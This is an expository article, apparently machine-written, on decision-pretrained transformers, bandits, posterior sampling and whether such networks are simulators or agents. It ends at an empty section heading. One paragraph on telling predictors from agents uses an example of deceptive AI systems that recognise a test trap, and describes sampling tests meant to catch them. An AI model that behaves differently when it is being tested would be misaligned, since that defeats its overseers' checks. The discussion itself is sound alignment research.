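# Simulator or agent: how to understand transformers trained to predict optimal decisions

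## How a transformer is trained to predict an expert's action

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and outputs predictions about it. In language models, transformers predict the next word. Researchers also train them on records of decisions, which contain the situations somebody was in, the actions they took and the rewards that followed. In one method, the network gets such a record from a decision problem and learns to predict what an expert who knows the problem would do. After training, the researchers let the network act on its own predictions.

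In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a network on slot machines with five arms, each with its own average payout. Given a log of past pulls, the network was trained only to output the best arm. It was never trained to try arms out, yet it explored when the researchers gave it a new machine and an empty log. Over 500 pulls, it lost about as little reward as UCB and Thompson sampling, two classical algorithms designed for this task.

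On the agent view, such a network itself seeks reward and picks actions for their consequences. On the simulator view, it predicts what experts would do, and any goals belong to the experts. Lee and colleagues do not discuss their results in these terms, but their training procedure bears on the question, and so does the difference between what the expert knows and what the network receives as input.

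### Bandits, policies and regret

The standard toy problem in this field is the *bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain the name in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. A gambler plays a slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out at random from a distribution she cannot see. Every pull earns her money and also teaches her something, but these two aims conflict because the arm that has paid best so far may not be the best one, and she can only find out by pulling the others.

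A player who always takes the arm that looks best can get stuck. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms that pay 1 with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the player starts with the worst arm and wins twice. Her estimate for the other two arms is still 0.5, because she has never tried them. Her estimate for the worst arm falls towards its true value of 0.7 but stays above 0.5, so she keeps pulling it.

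Most decision problems also have states. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a rule for rewards, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode. Lee and colleagues use an MDP called Dark Room. The player stands in a 10 × 10 grid and knows its coordinates. It can move in four directions or stay put, and it gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on a goal square it cannot see. An episode lasts 100 steps. A bandit is the special case of an MDP with one state and one step.

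A *task* here means one MDP, such as Dark Room with the goal in a given square. A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state, such as "always pull arm 2". The optimal policy for a task is the one with the highest expected total reward, which in Dark Room means walking straight to the goal and staying there.

*Regret* is the reward that a player loses by comparison with optimal play. For a bandit whose arm $a$ pays $\mu_a$ on average, the regret after $K$ pulls is

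$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\mu_{a^\star} - \mu_{a_k}\right),$$

where $a^\star$ is the best arm and $a_k$ the arm that the player pulled at step $k$. Ten pulls of a 0.7 arm when a 0.9 arm is available add 2 to the regret.

The remaining two terms describe what a player believes. A *prior* is a probability distribution over tasks before any evidence, such as "every payout rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely". The *posterior* is that distribution updated on the evidence. For arms that either win or lose, the player can update this prior by counting. The player starts with two numbers, both equal to 1, and adds one to the first for every win and one to the second for every loss. After three wins and one loss, the numbers are 4 and 2, and the expected payout rate is 4/6, or about 0.67. With so few pulls, the posterior is still wide, and a rate of 0.4 remains quite possible.

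### Decision pretraining, step by step

Lee and colleagues call their network a decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT. To make one training example they do the following.

1. Sample a task $\tau$ from a distribution of tasks. For the bandits they draw five average payouts uniformly between 0 and 1, and each pull returns the arm's average plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.
2. Collect a *context* $D$, a list of transitions (state, action, next state, reward) from that task. Whoever chooses these actions need not play well. In the bandits the researchers draw the action frequencies at random, with a varying tilt towards one random arm; in Dark Room the player wanders about at random.
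3. Sample a query state $s_{\text{query}}$, independently of the context. A bandit has only one state, so there this step does nothing.
4. Label the query state with an action $a^\star$ from the optimal policy for $\tau$. The researchers built the task, so they can work out the answer: the arm with the highest true average, or a step in the direction of the goal.

Written as a probability distribution, the recipe is

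$$P_{\text{pre}} = p(\tau)\; p(D \mid \tau)\; p(s_{\text{query}})\; \pi^\star_\tau(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}}),$$

with one factor for each of the four steps.

The context and the label appear in separate factors that share only the task. Given the task, the label doesn't depend on the context. So the context can help the network predict the label only by giving information about the task.

The network $M_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the label:

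$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{pre}}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log M_\theta\left(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\right).$$

Here $D_j$ is the first $j$ transitions of the context. The sum means that the network has to predict the same label from one transition, from two, and so on up to $n$ (500 in the bandit experiment). The loss at a given position is about 0.22 if the network gives the correct arm a probability of 0.8, 1.61 if it gives 0.2, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. The loss therefore heavily penalizes unfounded confidence. With five interchangeable arms and no evidence, the best prediction is 0.2 for each, and the network can improve on this only as the context provides evidence about which arm is correct.

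The network is small by current standards, with four layers of four attention heads each, and is trained on 100,000 examples for the basic bandits. Its input is the query state, padded with zeros, followed by one vector per transition. Lee and colleagues leave out the usual positional encoding because the order of transitions often carries no information about the task. The method has changed little since. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes almost the same set-up for bandits, with a constant start token in place of the query state, and *Vintix II* (2026) scales decision pretraining up to several domains at once, with a different output stage for the actions.

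Two features of this procedure matter for the dispute between the views. One is that the label never enters the context. It appears only in the loss, on the output side. A context may well include pulls of the best arm, but nothing marks them as such, and in the standard bandit and Dark Room data whoever made those pulls did not know which arm or square was the right one. (For their theoretical analysis Lee and colleagues use a modified version whose input also holds a series of states with the expert's actions in them. For bandits that series is empty and the two versions coincide.)

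No part of the training maximises reward. The loss contains no reward term, and rewards appear in the context as numbers that serve as evidence about the task. The network does not act during training. The researchers collect the contexts beforehand, so the network's outputs do not change what it sees next, and training cannot reinforce an action for the information it brings. The training objective depends on reward only through the label, because "optimal" means optimal for reward.

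This makes the simulator view the natural first interpretation. But a network that predicts reward-maximising actions well enough might do so by working out which action has the best consequences, and the training objective alone doesn't rule that out.

### Putting the model in charge

Lee and colleagues deploy the trained model in two ways. Offline, it gets a context that somebody else collected from a new task, and this context stays fixed while the model acts. At each state, the model computes the probability of each action and takes the most probable one.

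In online deployment, the context starts empty. The model now *samples* its action from the predicted distribution, so it pulls an arm with probability 0.3 about three times in ten. After each episode, its states, actions and rewards go into the context. The weights stay frozen in both kinds of deployment, so any improvement has to come from the longer context, whereas a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm would update its parameters or keep running statistics.

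On a new slot machine with five arms, the context is empty and a well-trained model gives each arm a probability near one fifth, so the first pull is close to random. If the model pulls arm 3 and receives 0.1, that is weak evidence against arm 3. The probability that arm 3 is best drops and the others rise a little, so the model is less likely to pull arm 3 next. After a few dozen pulls, most of the probability is on one or two arms, and the model rarely tries the rest.

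The exploration comes from the model's uncertainty about which arm the expert would choose, which the sampling rule turns into varied behaviour. The researchers choose this rule, and it is not part of the weights. With the same weights, the network acts cautiously offline when they take the most probable action and explores online when they sample. Lee and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the sampled behaviour is identical to posterior sampling, a known Bayesian method of exploration.

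When the model is used online, it fills its own context, whereas other players filled the contexts it was trained on. Lee and colleagues list this among the ways deployment can depart from the training distribution.

### Three other training targets

Like DPT, several other models take in a history and output an action, but their training objectives differ.

*Algorithm distillation* (AD) comes from Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and save each complete learning history, from the first fumbling episodes to competent play. A transformer then learns to predict each next action from the history before it, with the loss

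$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\left(a^{(n)}_t \mid h^{(n)}_{t-1}, o^{(n)}_t\right),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far in task $n$ and $o_t$ the current observation. Early in a history the correct prediction is a clumsy move, since that is what the learner did. Later it is a better one. If the context is long enough to span several episodes, the network can predict accurately only by picking up how the learner improves, and Laskin and colleagues found that the trained model did go on improving in new tasks with its weights frozen.

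*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) also trains a network to predict a logged action, but the input includes the return-to-go, which is the sum of rewards the player in the log collected from that moment on. This number is unknown at test time, so the user sets a target. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next target is 7. The logs don't have to come from an expert. In one small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks through a graph, and it found shortest paths when they conditioned it on high returns.

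By contrast, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains on reward. A recurrent network plays several episodes in a row in the same task and keeps its internal memory from one to the next. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise total discounted reward over the whole series, which is equivalent to minimising a form of cumulative regret. Exploration that lowers reward in the first episode is therefore worthwhile if it raises reward enough in later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this objective creates an implicit need to explore quickly. If any of these methods clearly fits the agent view, *RL²* does.

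| Method | What the training predicts or maximises | What the expert knows |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-pretrained transformer | Predicts the optimal action in a query state | The task itself |
| Algorithm distillation | Predicts the learner's next action | Only the history so far |
| Decision Transformer | Predicts the logged action, given the return that followed | Nothing in particular; any player will do |
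| RL² | Maximises total reward over several episodes in one task | There is no expert |

The right-hand column draws heavily on *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024), which puts AD and DPT into one mathematical framework and distinguishes them by what the expert's choice may depend on. In AD it depends on the past trajectory and the current state, which are also available to the network, whereas in DPT it depends on the environment, which is hidden from the network. The paper adds an approximate DPT, whose expert estimates the best action without access to the environment, using the complete trajectory, including the steps after the one the network is predicting.

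A network trained only to predict an expert's actions can earn more reward than one trained on reward, so the type of training may not be what separates a simulator from an agent. On the hardest bandit tested by Duan and colleagues, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a method that is Bayes-optimal for bandits with discounted reward and no time limit. When they trained the same network by supervised learning on trajectories produced by the Gittins method, it matched that method. The Gittins method has to discover the best arm, so its actions include exploration, and a network that copies them copies the exploration too. The expert in DPT already knows the best arm, so it never explores and gives the network no exploration to copy. What the expert knows seems to explain the difference between these cases better than whether the training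 uses labels or rewards.

### When nobody knows the optimal action

The labels are the hardest part of decision pretraining to obtain. Researchers can easily look up the optimal action for a bandit they invented, but in many realistic problems nobody knows it, even for the training tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a substitute in Dark Room. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a separate policy for 1,000 episodes in each of the 80 training tasks, or 80,000 episodes in total. They drew the contexts from these episodes and used the learned policies' actions as labels instead of the optimal actions.

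The resulting model performed on par with the original DPT and beat AD. The comparison with AD is more informative, because both methods learned from the same PPO data and differed only in what they predicted. It was also fair to AD, since Lee and colleagues trained AD to predict actions from later episodes, tried several gaps and kept the best one, 100 episodes. Another variant, which combined PPO labels with contexts from random play, did marginally worse than the other DPT models in some settings. In their discussion, Lee and colleagues conclude that using PPO labels slightly reduces performance.

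It is unclear how much this relaxes the requirement. A thousand episodes of 100 steps make 100,000 steps per task, and Lee and colleagues report that PPO successfully learns each Dark Room task with that much experience, so the substitute labels were probably close to optimal. The experiment supports the claim that the expert can learn the task through long practice instead of being given the answer, but it gives little reason to think that labels from a mediocre player would be good enough.

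Later work routinely uses substitute labels. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) obtains DPT labels by relabelling the learning histories with the actions of the final, converged policy. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) replaces the rewards in the context with preferences between alternatives. Its direct extension of DPT still needs the target actions, and the paper treats this requirement as a limitation to remove.

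*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) does not use an expert. Its transformer estimates a value for each action, and the training target for the action taken is the reward received plus the highest estimated value at the next step. At deployment the model takes the action with the highest estimate. These values depend partly on the context, so in principle this target can value an action for the information it reveals, which the DPT loss cannot do. A model trained this way has no expert to simulate, so calling it a simulator would require a different argument.

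## What the simulator view and the agent view claim

### A rule and the characters it produces

The simulator view grew out of attempts to describe GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A user generates text by sampling a next word from the model's predicted probabilities, appending it and running the model again. Repeating this can produce a story in which a thief plans a robbery and a detective tries to stop her. The characters have conflicting goals, and both characters disappear when the scene changes. By 2022, some frequent users of GPT-3 thought that neither goal belonged to the model.

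They distinguished a rule from what it generates. The trained network is the rule, since it determines how any text is likely to continue. They called the network a *simulator* and the characters it generates *simulacra*, and compared the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but a wrong answer is evidence about her ability, not about the laws. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT-3 is evidence about the character that a particular prompt produced, and a different prompt may produce a character who gets it right.

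The main argument for the simulator view is that the training loss compares each prediction with the word that followed and ignores what the prediction might cause. If GPT-3 were an agent that wanted to predict text accurately, it would have a reason to steer stories towards repetitive passages that are easy to predict. Training cannot have rewarded such steering, because GPT-3, like DPT, does not write its own inputs during training. Proponents add that skill at prediction does not depend on the goals of whoever the network predicts. A good enough predictor can predict a saint, a murderer or a bad chess player, and improving its predictions does not make the chess player it predicts any stronger.

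On the simulator view, the network has learned how continuations depend on what came before, and this applies to many more situations than any demonstrator was in. This differs from copying a demonstrator, as in *behaviour cloning*, which in its original sense reconstructs one operator's skill from a record of what that operator did. GPT-3 learned from a huge number of writers, and most of the prompts people give it occur nowhere in its training data. For example, it can write a conversation between two people who never met.

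Most language models released since then have also gone through reinforcement learning, which makes the view harder to apply to them. The view fits DPT more easily because its training consists only of prediction.

### The simulator view of decision pretraining

If one applies the simulator view to DPT, which is an inference from its training procedure, the simulated characters are the optimal experts for the different tasks. A bandit with five arms has five kinds of expert, one for each arm that could be the best, and each of them pulls its arm for ever. Dark Room has one expert for each possible goal square. The context is evidence about the task and therefore about which expert supplies the label. An ideal predictor weights the experts by the posterior:

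$$M(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid D)\; \pi^\star_\tau(a \mid s).$$

If the context makes it 60% likely that arm 3 is best, 30% that arm 1 is and 10% that arm 5 is, the model should output 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for those arms and zero for the others.

The original view fits DPT imperfectly. GPT-3's training data contains characters with every sort of goal, so it seems odd to assign any one goal to the network. But DPT's experts all maximise reward perfectly, and differ only in the task they face.

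DPT also differs from a language model when it runs on its own outputs. A language model that continues a story produces more of the kind of text it learned from, but the deployed DPT model produces a history that resembles neither the play in its training contexts nor the play of an expert. The experts never explore, so if DPT is a simulator, its exploration comes from sampling a new expert at each pull rather than from any expert it simulates.

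### The case for calling the model an agent

The uniformity of the experts is also the best starting point for the agent view. One goal summarises everything DPT's experts do, whereas no single goal would help a network predict both a saint and a murderer. Dark Room has 100 possible goal squares and 100 positions, so a table of expert actions would need 10,000 entries. A network would not need the table if it estimated where the reward is and worked out which step leads there. In tasks with many more states, a table becomes impossible, and a general procedure for finding rewarding actions may be the simplest solution that training can reach. A network that used this procedure would have an estimate of how the world works, a criterion of success and a method for choosing actions by their consequences, which is enough to make it an agent on the agent view.

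A related argument is that predicting a behaviour accurately can be harder than producing it. For example, a web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The page's writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factorise each product to predict the factors that follow. DPT similarly has to infer from noisy payouts what the researchers can look up. In an MDP, the right action also depends on which states it leads to and what rewards are available there, so the network may have to reason about consequences to predict that action in a new task.

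The strength of this argument depends on the tasks. A bandit requires very little planning, because the network only has to estimate which arm has the highest average reward. In Dark Room, it has to remember where it found a reward and move toward that spot. Researchers understand DPT best on these tasks, but they are poor tests for consequentialist reasoning.

A defender of the simulator view can also accept that the network contains a planner, because the network might use planning to predict the expert. A chess commentator, for example, has to calculate variations to predict a grandmaster's next move, but she doesn't need to want White to win. However, the commentator's own goals show in what she does outside the game, and DPT has no other behaviour to compare. If someone executes every action DPT predicts, the distinction between predicting a reward seeker and being one is only verbal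 unless it makes a difference to those actions.

The two views imply different behaviour if the agent view claims specifically that DPT is a return-maximising agent. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A second arm always gives the same unknown reward, which is 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 0.1 with probability 0.9. With 100 pulls left, a return-maximising agent tries the second arm at once, because this lowers its expected reward on the first pull by 0.32 but raises its expected total over the remaining 99 by 3.96. With one pull left, it chooses the first arm. A model that predicts the choices of experts who know the rewards gives the second arm a probability of 0.1 in both cases, because the chance that it is the best arm does not depend on how many pulls remain. If the model samples from its predictions, it will take ten pulls on average to try the second arm, and it may still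 try it on the last pull.

### Critics of the simulator view

Some critics find the simulator view uninformative. Saying that a language model produced a sentence because it was simulating a person who would say it doesn't explain how the network works. The word "simulator" can also suggest too much. Generating text word by word under a fixed rule is simulation in a loose sense, but it doesn't imply that the network contains a running model of the people and events behind the text. Others object that we can't tell what kind of system prediction training produces without experiments. Defenders answer that the view was meant to keep people from confusing the network with the characters it simulates, and that it succeeds at this even if it seems obvious afterwards.

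The objection that the simulator view is empty is weaker for DPT. Nobody can list the characters in GPT-3's training data or say how common each one is, so almost any output is compatible with some simulation. In a bandit experiment, researchers choose the distribution of tasks, so they can compute the posterior for a given context and compare it with the model's output. The simulator view then predicts specific numbers, which the model may fail to match.

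### Formal definitions of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time, against 30% if it goes left. The experimenters then lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and make sure that the mouse can learn of this. If the mouse starts going left, it has adapted to a change in the consequences of its actions. Kenton and colleagues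 turn this into a procedure that intervenes on each part of a system and records which other parts respond. They require the response to disappear when the decision no longer has any effect, which rules out systems that react for some other reason.

According to Kenton and colleagues, a learned reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent, because its weights no longer change. They do count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They treat a thermostat the same way. An existing thermostat would keep turning on the heater even if the heater now cooled the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

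Whether the frozen DPT model counts as an agent depends on what one calls its policy. If the policy is the complete function from contexts to actions, it is fixed, and the general conclusion about frozen policies applies. But the model's behaviour can still change as its context grows, even though its weights don't. Suppose the researchers swap the payouts of arms 2 and 4 and start a new run with an empty context. After enough pulls, the model mostly takes arm 4 where it would have taken arm 2. If the policy is the behaviour the model settles into within a task, it has adapted. Kenton and colleagues allow a system to become aware of a change through repeated trials, and they measure its decision rule after learning has converged. On that reading, which is an inference from their definition, the frozen model together with its growing context qualifies as an agent.

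DPT qualifies as an agent only for the kinds of change that occurred in training, and may be a device for others. For example, each pull of arm 1 in a bandit might raise the later payouts of arm 2. DPT's training tasks contain nothing like this, so the model would probably treat the rising payouts as noise. A system that adapted to any change in the effects of its actions would learn to pull arm 1 first.

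The training process also adapts, but indirectly. If the researchers change the arms' rewards, they compute different labels, and a retrained network learns to predict those. The optimiser that adjusts the weights does not respond directly to reward. If the researchers changed the rewards in the contexts but kept the old labels, the optimiser would train the network to predict the old labels from the new contexts. So only the part of the process that finds the optimal action adapts to the consequences of actions. That part is a researcher with access to the true averages or, in the Dark Room variant, a PPO learner.

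It also matters whose actions have the consequences. Suppose an arm breaks whenever the network pulls it but works normally for everyone else. RL² training would adjust to the broken arm, because the network itself plays during training. Decision pretraining would be unaffected, so by this test it responds only to the effects of the expert's actions.

A reply to Kenton and colleagues' online summary of *Discovering Agents* objects that most people think of agents as physical systems and will find it odd to call a system together with its creation process an agent. The reply also treats agency as a matter of degree. Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables affects which parts of a system count as decisions. For example, the two verdicts on the frozen model agree on everything the model does and differ only in where they separate the policy from the information it uses.

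Other definitions look only at behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of what a system did. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* pursues one of several goals and makes occasional mistakes. With equal prior weight on the two, the probability that the system is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g},$$

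where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that the agent models and the device models give to the observed actions. In a small grid with four balloons, a triangle that went straight to one balloon was about 940 times more probable as an agent than as a device. One that ran in circles was overwhelmingly more probable as a device. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the method's only tests were in small gridworlds.

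Orseau and colleagues do not require the system to plan internally. They mention AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves. Similarly, "it wants high payouts" predicts most of what DPT does late in a run. But "it chooses each arm as often as that arm is likely to be the best" is about as short, and also predicts the early pulls and the occasional exploration at the end. This second description is a device in their sense, so which explanation is better depends on whether the list of devices includes it.

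The method can also represent a system that changes goals. In one trajectory, the system headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The agent explanation was far better than the device explanation when goal changes were allowed, and worse when they were not. One could try to describe a DPT run this way, as a succession of experts. The description would work late in a run, when the model seldom changes arm. Early on, it would lose much of its advantage, because the model may draw a different expert at nearly every pull and the method penalizes each switch.

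MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a quantity. They ask how much better than chance one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function $U$ with some level of competence:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{D} \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D} \right).$$

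Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $D$ runs over its decisions, $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision and $n_D$ is the number of options. The policies $\pi'$ are the most random ones that reach each attainable level of expected utility. A mouse that goes towards visible cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

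With five arms, the maximum score is about 1.61 per pull. On the first pull of a run, a well-trained DPT model chooses almost uniformly and adds nothing to its score. As evidence accumulates, its choices become predictable from the goal of high reward, and the score rises. During training, however, the network's outputs do not affect any reward. The score for reward is then zero, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has no goal-directedness towards a utility it cannot affect. The outputs do affect the prediction loss, so the score for accurate prediction would be high. The same weights are directed at accurate prediction in training and at reward in deployment because the network's outputs affect different things in the two settings.

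### Training on the worst action

If researchers repeated the bandit training with the same contexts, network and loss, but labeled each example with the worst arm, the network would learn the probability that each arm is the worst. If they then chose arms by sampling from its predictions, it would try several arms and gradually settle on the one with the lowest average reward.

It should even be as good at choosing the worst arm as DPT is at choosing the best. The average payouts are uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise is symmetric, so replacing every reward $r$ with $1 - r$ yields an equally likely bandit in which the best and worst arms have traded places. The two tasks are therefore equally hard for an ideal predictor.

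So the goal comes from the labels. Neither the loss nor the architecture makes the network favour high rewards in its context. The researchers could equally have trained it to choose the third-best arm by using that arm as the label. This fits the simulator view's claim that predictive skill does not depend on the goals of whoever is being predicted.

It leaves open whether the result is an agent. Reversing the sign of the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm also produces a reward minimiser, but that doesn't prove that reinforcement learning cannot produce agents. The definitions above do not distinguish the two networks either, because both would adapt if the payouts changed. MacDermott and colleagues say that a policy that minimises a utility can be just as goal-directed as one that maximises it, although they mention a variant of their measure that would give the minimiser a negative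 score.

Suppose half the training examples are labelled with the best arm and half with the worst, and nothing in the input indicates which. Once the network has identified both arms, its best prediction is 0.5 for each. In deployment, it would keep switching between the most and least rewarding arms throughout the run. This behaviour is easier to describe as predicting two kinds of expert than as pursuing a goal. The standard DPT looks like an agent partly because its training labels come from only one kind of expert.

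### Telling a predictor from an agent

In 2023, alignment researchers proposed two behavioural differences between predictors and agents, with language models in mind. One is *sensitivity to information about the predicted distribution*. Suppose one model predicts what helpful AI systems would do, and another is itself trying to be helpful. If both receive reliable evidence that most helpful systems answer in a certain way, the predictor should move towards that answer. The agent should move less, but it may still move a little, since what other helpful systems do is some evidence about what helps. The test can therefore rank models by how much they move, but it can't settle whether a single model is a predictor or an agent. It also fails if the model doesn't believe the information. A simple version of the test fills the prompt with poor play.

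This test is hard to apply to DPT because evidence about which expert is likely is also evidence about the task. If the model learns that arm 3 is usually best, it should pull arm 3 more often whether it is a predictor or a return-maximising agent. To separate the two, the evidence would have to be about the experts and not the rewards, such as evidence that the experts in this set of tasks choose the worst arm. A predictor should follow those experts, but an agent should not. The standard training data contains no such variation among experts, so the model has had no chance to learn what this evidence means. Researchers would first have to train a model on several kinds of expert.

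The other difference is *aggregation*. A predictor spreads its output over the whole distribution, while an agent is a single member of it. In the original example, 99% of deceptive AI systems would recognise a particular trap. An actual deceptive system will most likely recognise it every time. A model that predicts such systems should fall for the trap in about 1% of samples, which testers can detect if they sample often enough.

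Researchers can hold a context fixed and query DPT many times. If the posterior puts 60% on arm 3, 30% on arm 1 and 10% on arm 5, the simulator view predicts that DPT will choose the arms in those proportions. A single expert would choose the same arm every time, and so would a return-maximising agent unless two arms were tied for best. Statistical tests of posterior sampling build on this idea.

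A match would be strong evidence against the claim that DPT is a return-maximising agent, but weaker evidence against agency in general. The loss is lowest for calibrated probabilities, so any network that minimises it will produce them, whatever its internal computation. Thompson sampling also randomises actions, and people use it deliberately to earn reward.

The table lists what each view predicts for DPT. The entries are inferences from the two views. The last column assumes a return-maximising agent, because a vaguer agent view predicts very little.

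| | Simulator view | Agent view |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The model tries each action as often as it is likely to be optimal, however many steps remain. | The model explores when the information is worth its cost, and less as the end approaches. |
| Prompts | Anything that changes which expert is likely changes behaviour, including signs of the expert's skill or aims if these varied in training. | Only information about rewards and dynamics matters. |
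| Own past actions | The effect depends on who filled the training contexts. If those players knew the task, the model may take its own actions as evidence about it. | Only the results of past actions are evidence, since the model chose the actions without hidden knowledge. |
| Unfamiliar tasks | The model acts like an expert for the familiar tasks that best fit the context, even if this earns little. | The model keeps looking for reward and adapts its actions as far as its abilities allow. |

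## How predicting optimal actions leads to posterior sampling

### The best prediction under log loss

Suppose that a particular context occurs many times in the training data, and that the label is arm 3 in 60% of those examples, arm 1 in 30% and arm 5 in 10%. A network that outputs exactly these proportions has an average loss of 0.90 on them. A network that puts 0.98 on arm 3 and 0.01 on each of the other two has a lower loss whenever the label is arm 3, but a much higher one in the remaining 40% of cases, and its average is 1.85. No output beats the true proportions. For a query state $s$ and a context $D$, the expected loss is

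$$-\sum_a P(a \mid s, D)\, \log M(a \mid s, D),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of labels in the training data and $M$ is the network's output. This sum is smallest when $M = P$.

The proportions depend on which tasks could have produced the context. Splitting them up by task gives

$$P(a \mid s, D) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid s, D)\, \pi^\star_\tau(a \mid s) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid D)\, \pi^\star_\tau(a \mid s).$$

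The first equality holds because the label depends on the context only through the task. The second holds because the researchers draw the query state independently of the task, so the state carries no information about the task. This is the weighted sum of experts that the simulator view predicts.

A player could instead draw one task at random from the posterior and do what the expert for that task would do. Her probability of taking action $a$ would be the same sum. Sampling from the network's output therefore produces the same behaviour as hers, even though the network never outputs a task. In bandits, drawing a task and following its expert is called Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933.

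Thompson sampling usually keeps a probability distribution for each arm's payout, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest value. DPT skips these steps and outputs only the probability that each arm is best. Lee and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because computing a posterior over MDPs is usually intractable, while a trained network needs only one forward pass.

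The posterior in the formula is the ordinary one, which depends on the rewards and state changes in the context:

$$p(\tau \mid D) \propto p(\tau) \prod_j R_\tau(r_j \mid s_j, a_j)\, T_\tau(s'_j \mid s_j, a_j).$$

Here $R_\tau$ and $T_\tau$ are the task's rules for rewards and for next states. The training data also contains the choices of whoever collected the context. If the collector chose based only on the visible history, the choices had the same probability in every task, so they cancel out. Lee and colleagues call such a context *compliant*. If the collector knew the task, the choices are evidence about it, and the network learns to use them.

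### One expert for a whole episode

The derivation is complete for bandits, but an episode in an MDP consists of many actions. Posterior sampling draws one task at the start of the episode and follows that task's expert policy until the episode ends. A network that samples each action separately may instead follow a different task's expert policy at each step.

To close this gap, Lee and colleagues use the modified version of DPT whose input also includes a list $\xi$ of state-action pairs. In training, they pick the states at random and label them with the expert's actions. In deployment, the list contains the states the model has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there.

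Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues then makes three assumptions:

1. The network fits the training distribution exactly, so for every input its output equals the true proportions of the labels.
2. The training data covers every input that the network may receive, so that these proportions exist.
3. The contexts are compliant.

Under these assumptions, for any context $D$ and any task $\tau_c$ in which the model acts,

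$$P_{M}(\xi_H \mid D, \tau_c) = P_{\text{ps}}(\xi_H \mid D, \tau_c) \quad \text{for every trajectory } \xi_H.$$

The left side is the probability that the model produces a given sequence of states and actions over an episode of $H$ steps. The right side is the same probability for posterior sampling that uses the training distribution of tasks as its prior.

The first assumption is the most demanding. Lee and colleagues justify it with the standard result that, if the network can represent the true proportions, the average squared error of the best fit shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. Lin and colleagues add that a transformer can represent Thompson sampling for a class of bandits to any accuracy, with a number of layers that grows roughly as the square root of the number of pulls. Neither result guarantees that training finds the right weights,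 and *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* reports that trained models fail two conditions that every posterior sampler meets.

The proof works by updating the posterior on the actions in $\xi$. Before step $h$, the weight of each task is proportional to $p(\tau \mid D)$ times the probability that its expert would have taken all the actions so far. The model's next action therefore has probability

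$$M(a_h \mid s_h, D, \xi_{h-1}) = \frac{\sum_\tau p(\tau \mid D) \prod_{i \le h} \pi^\star_\tau(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_\tau p(\tau \mid D) \prod_{i < h} \pi^\star_\tau(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

The numerator at each step equals the denominator at the next one. When one multiplies the probabilities for all the steps, everything cancels except the last numerator:

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H} M(a_h \mid s_h, D, \xi_{h-1}) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid D) \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi^\star_\tau(a_h \mid s_h).$$

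The right side describes a player who draws one task and follows its expert for the whole episode. The model behaves like that player, although it samples every action separately and stores no choice of expert. The state changes do not affect the comparison, because the model and the player act in the same true task.

### A corridor with two possible goals

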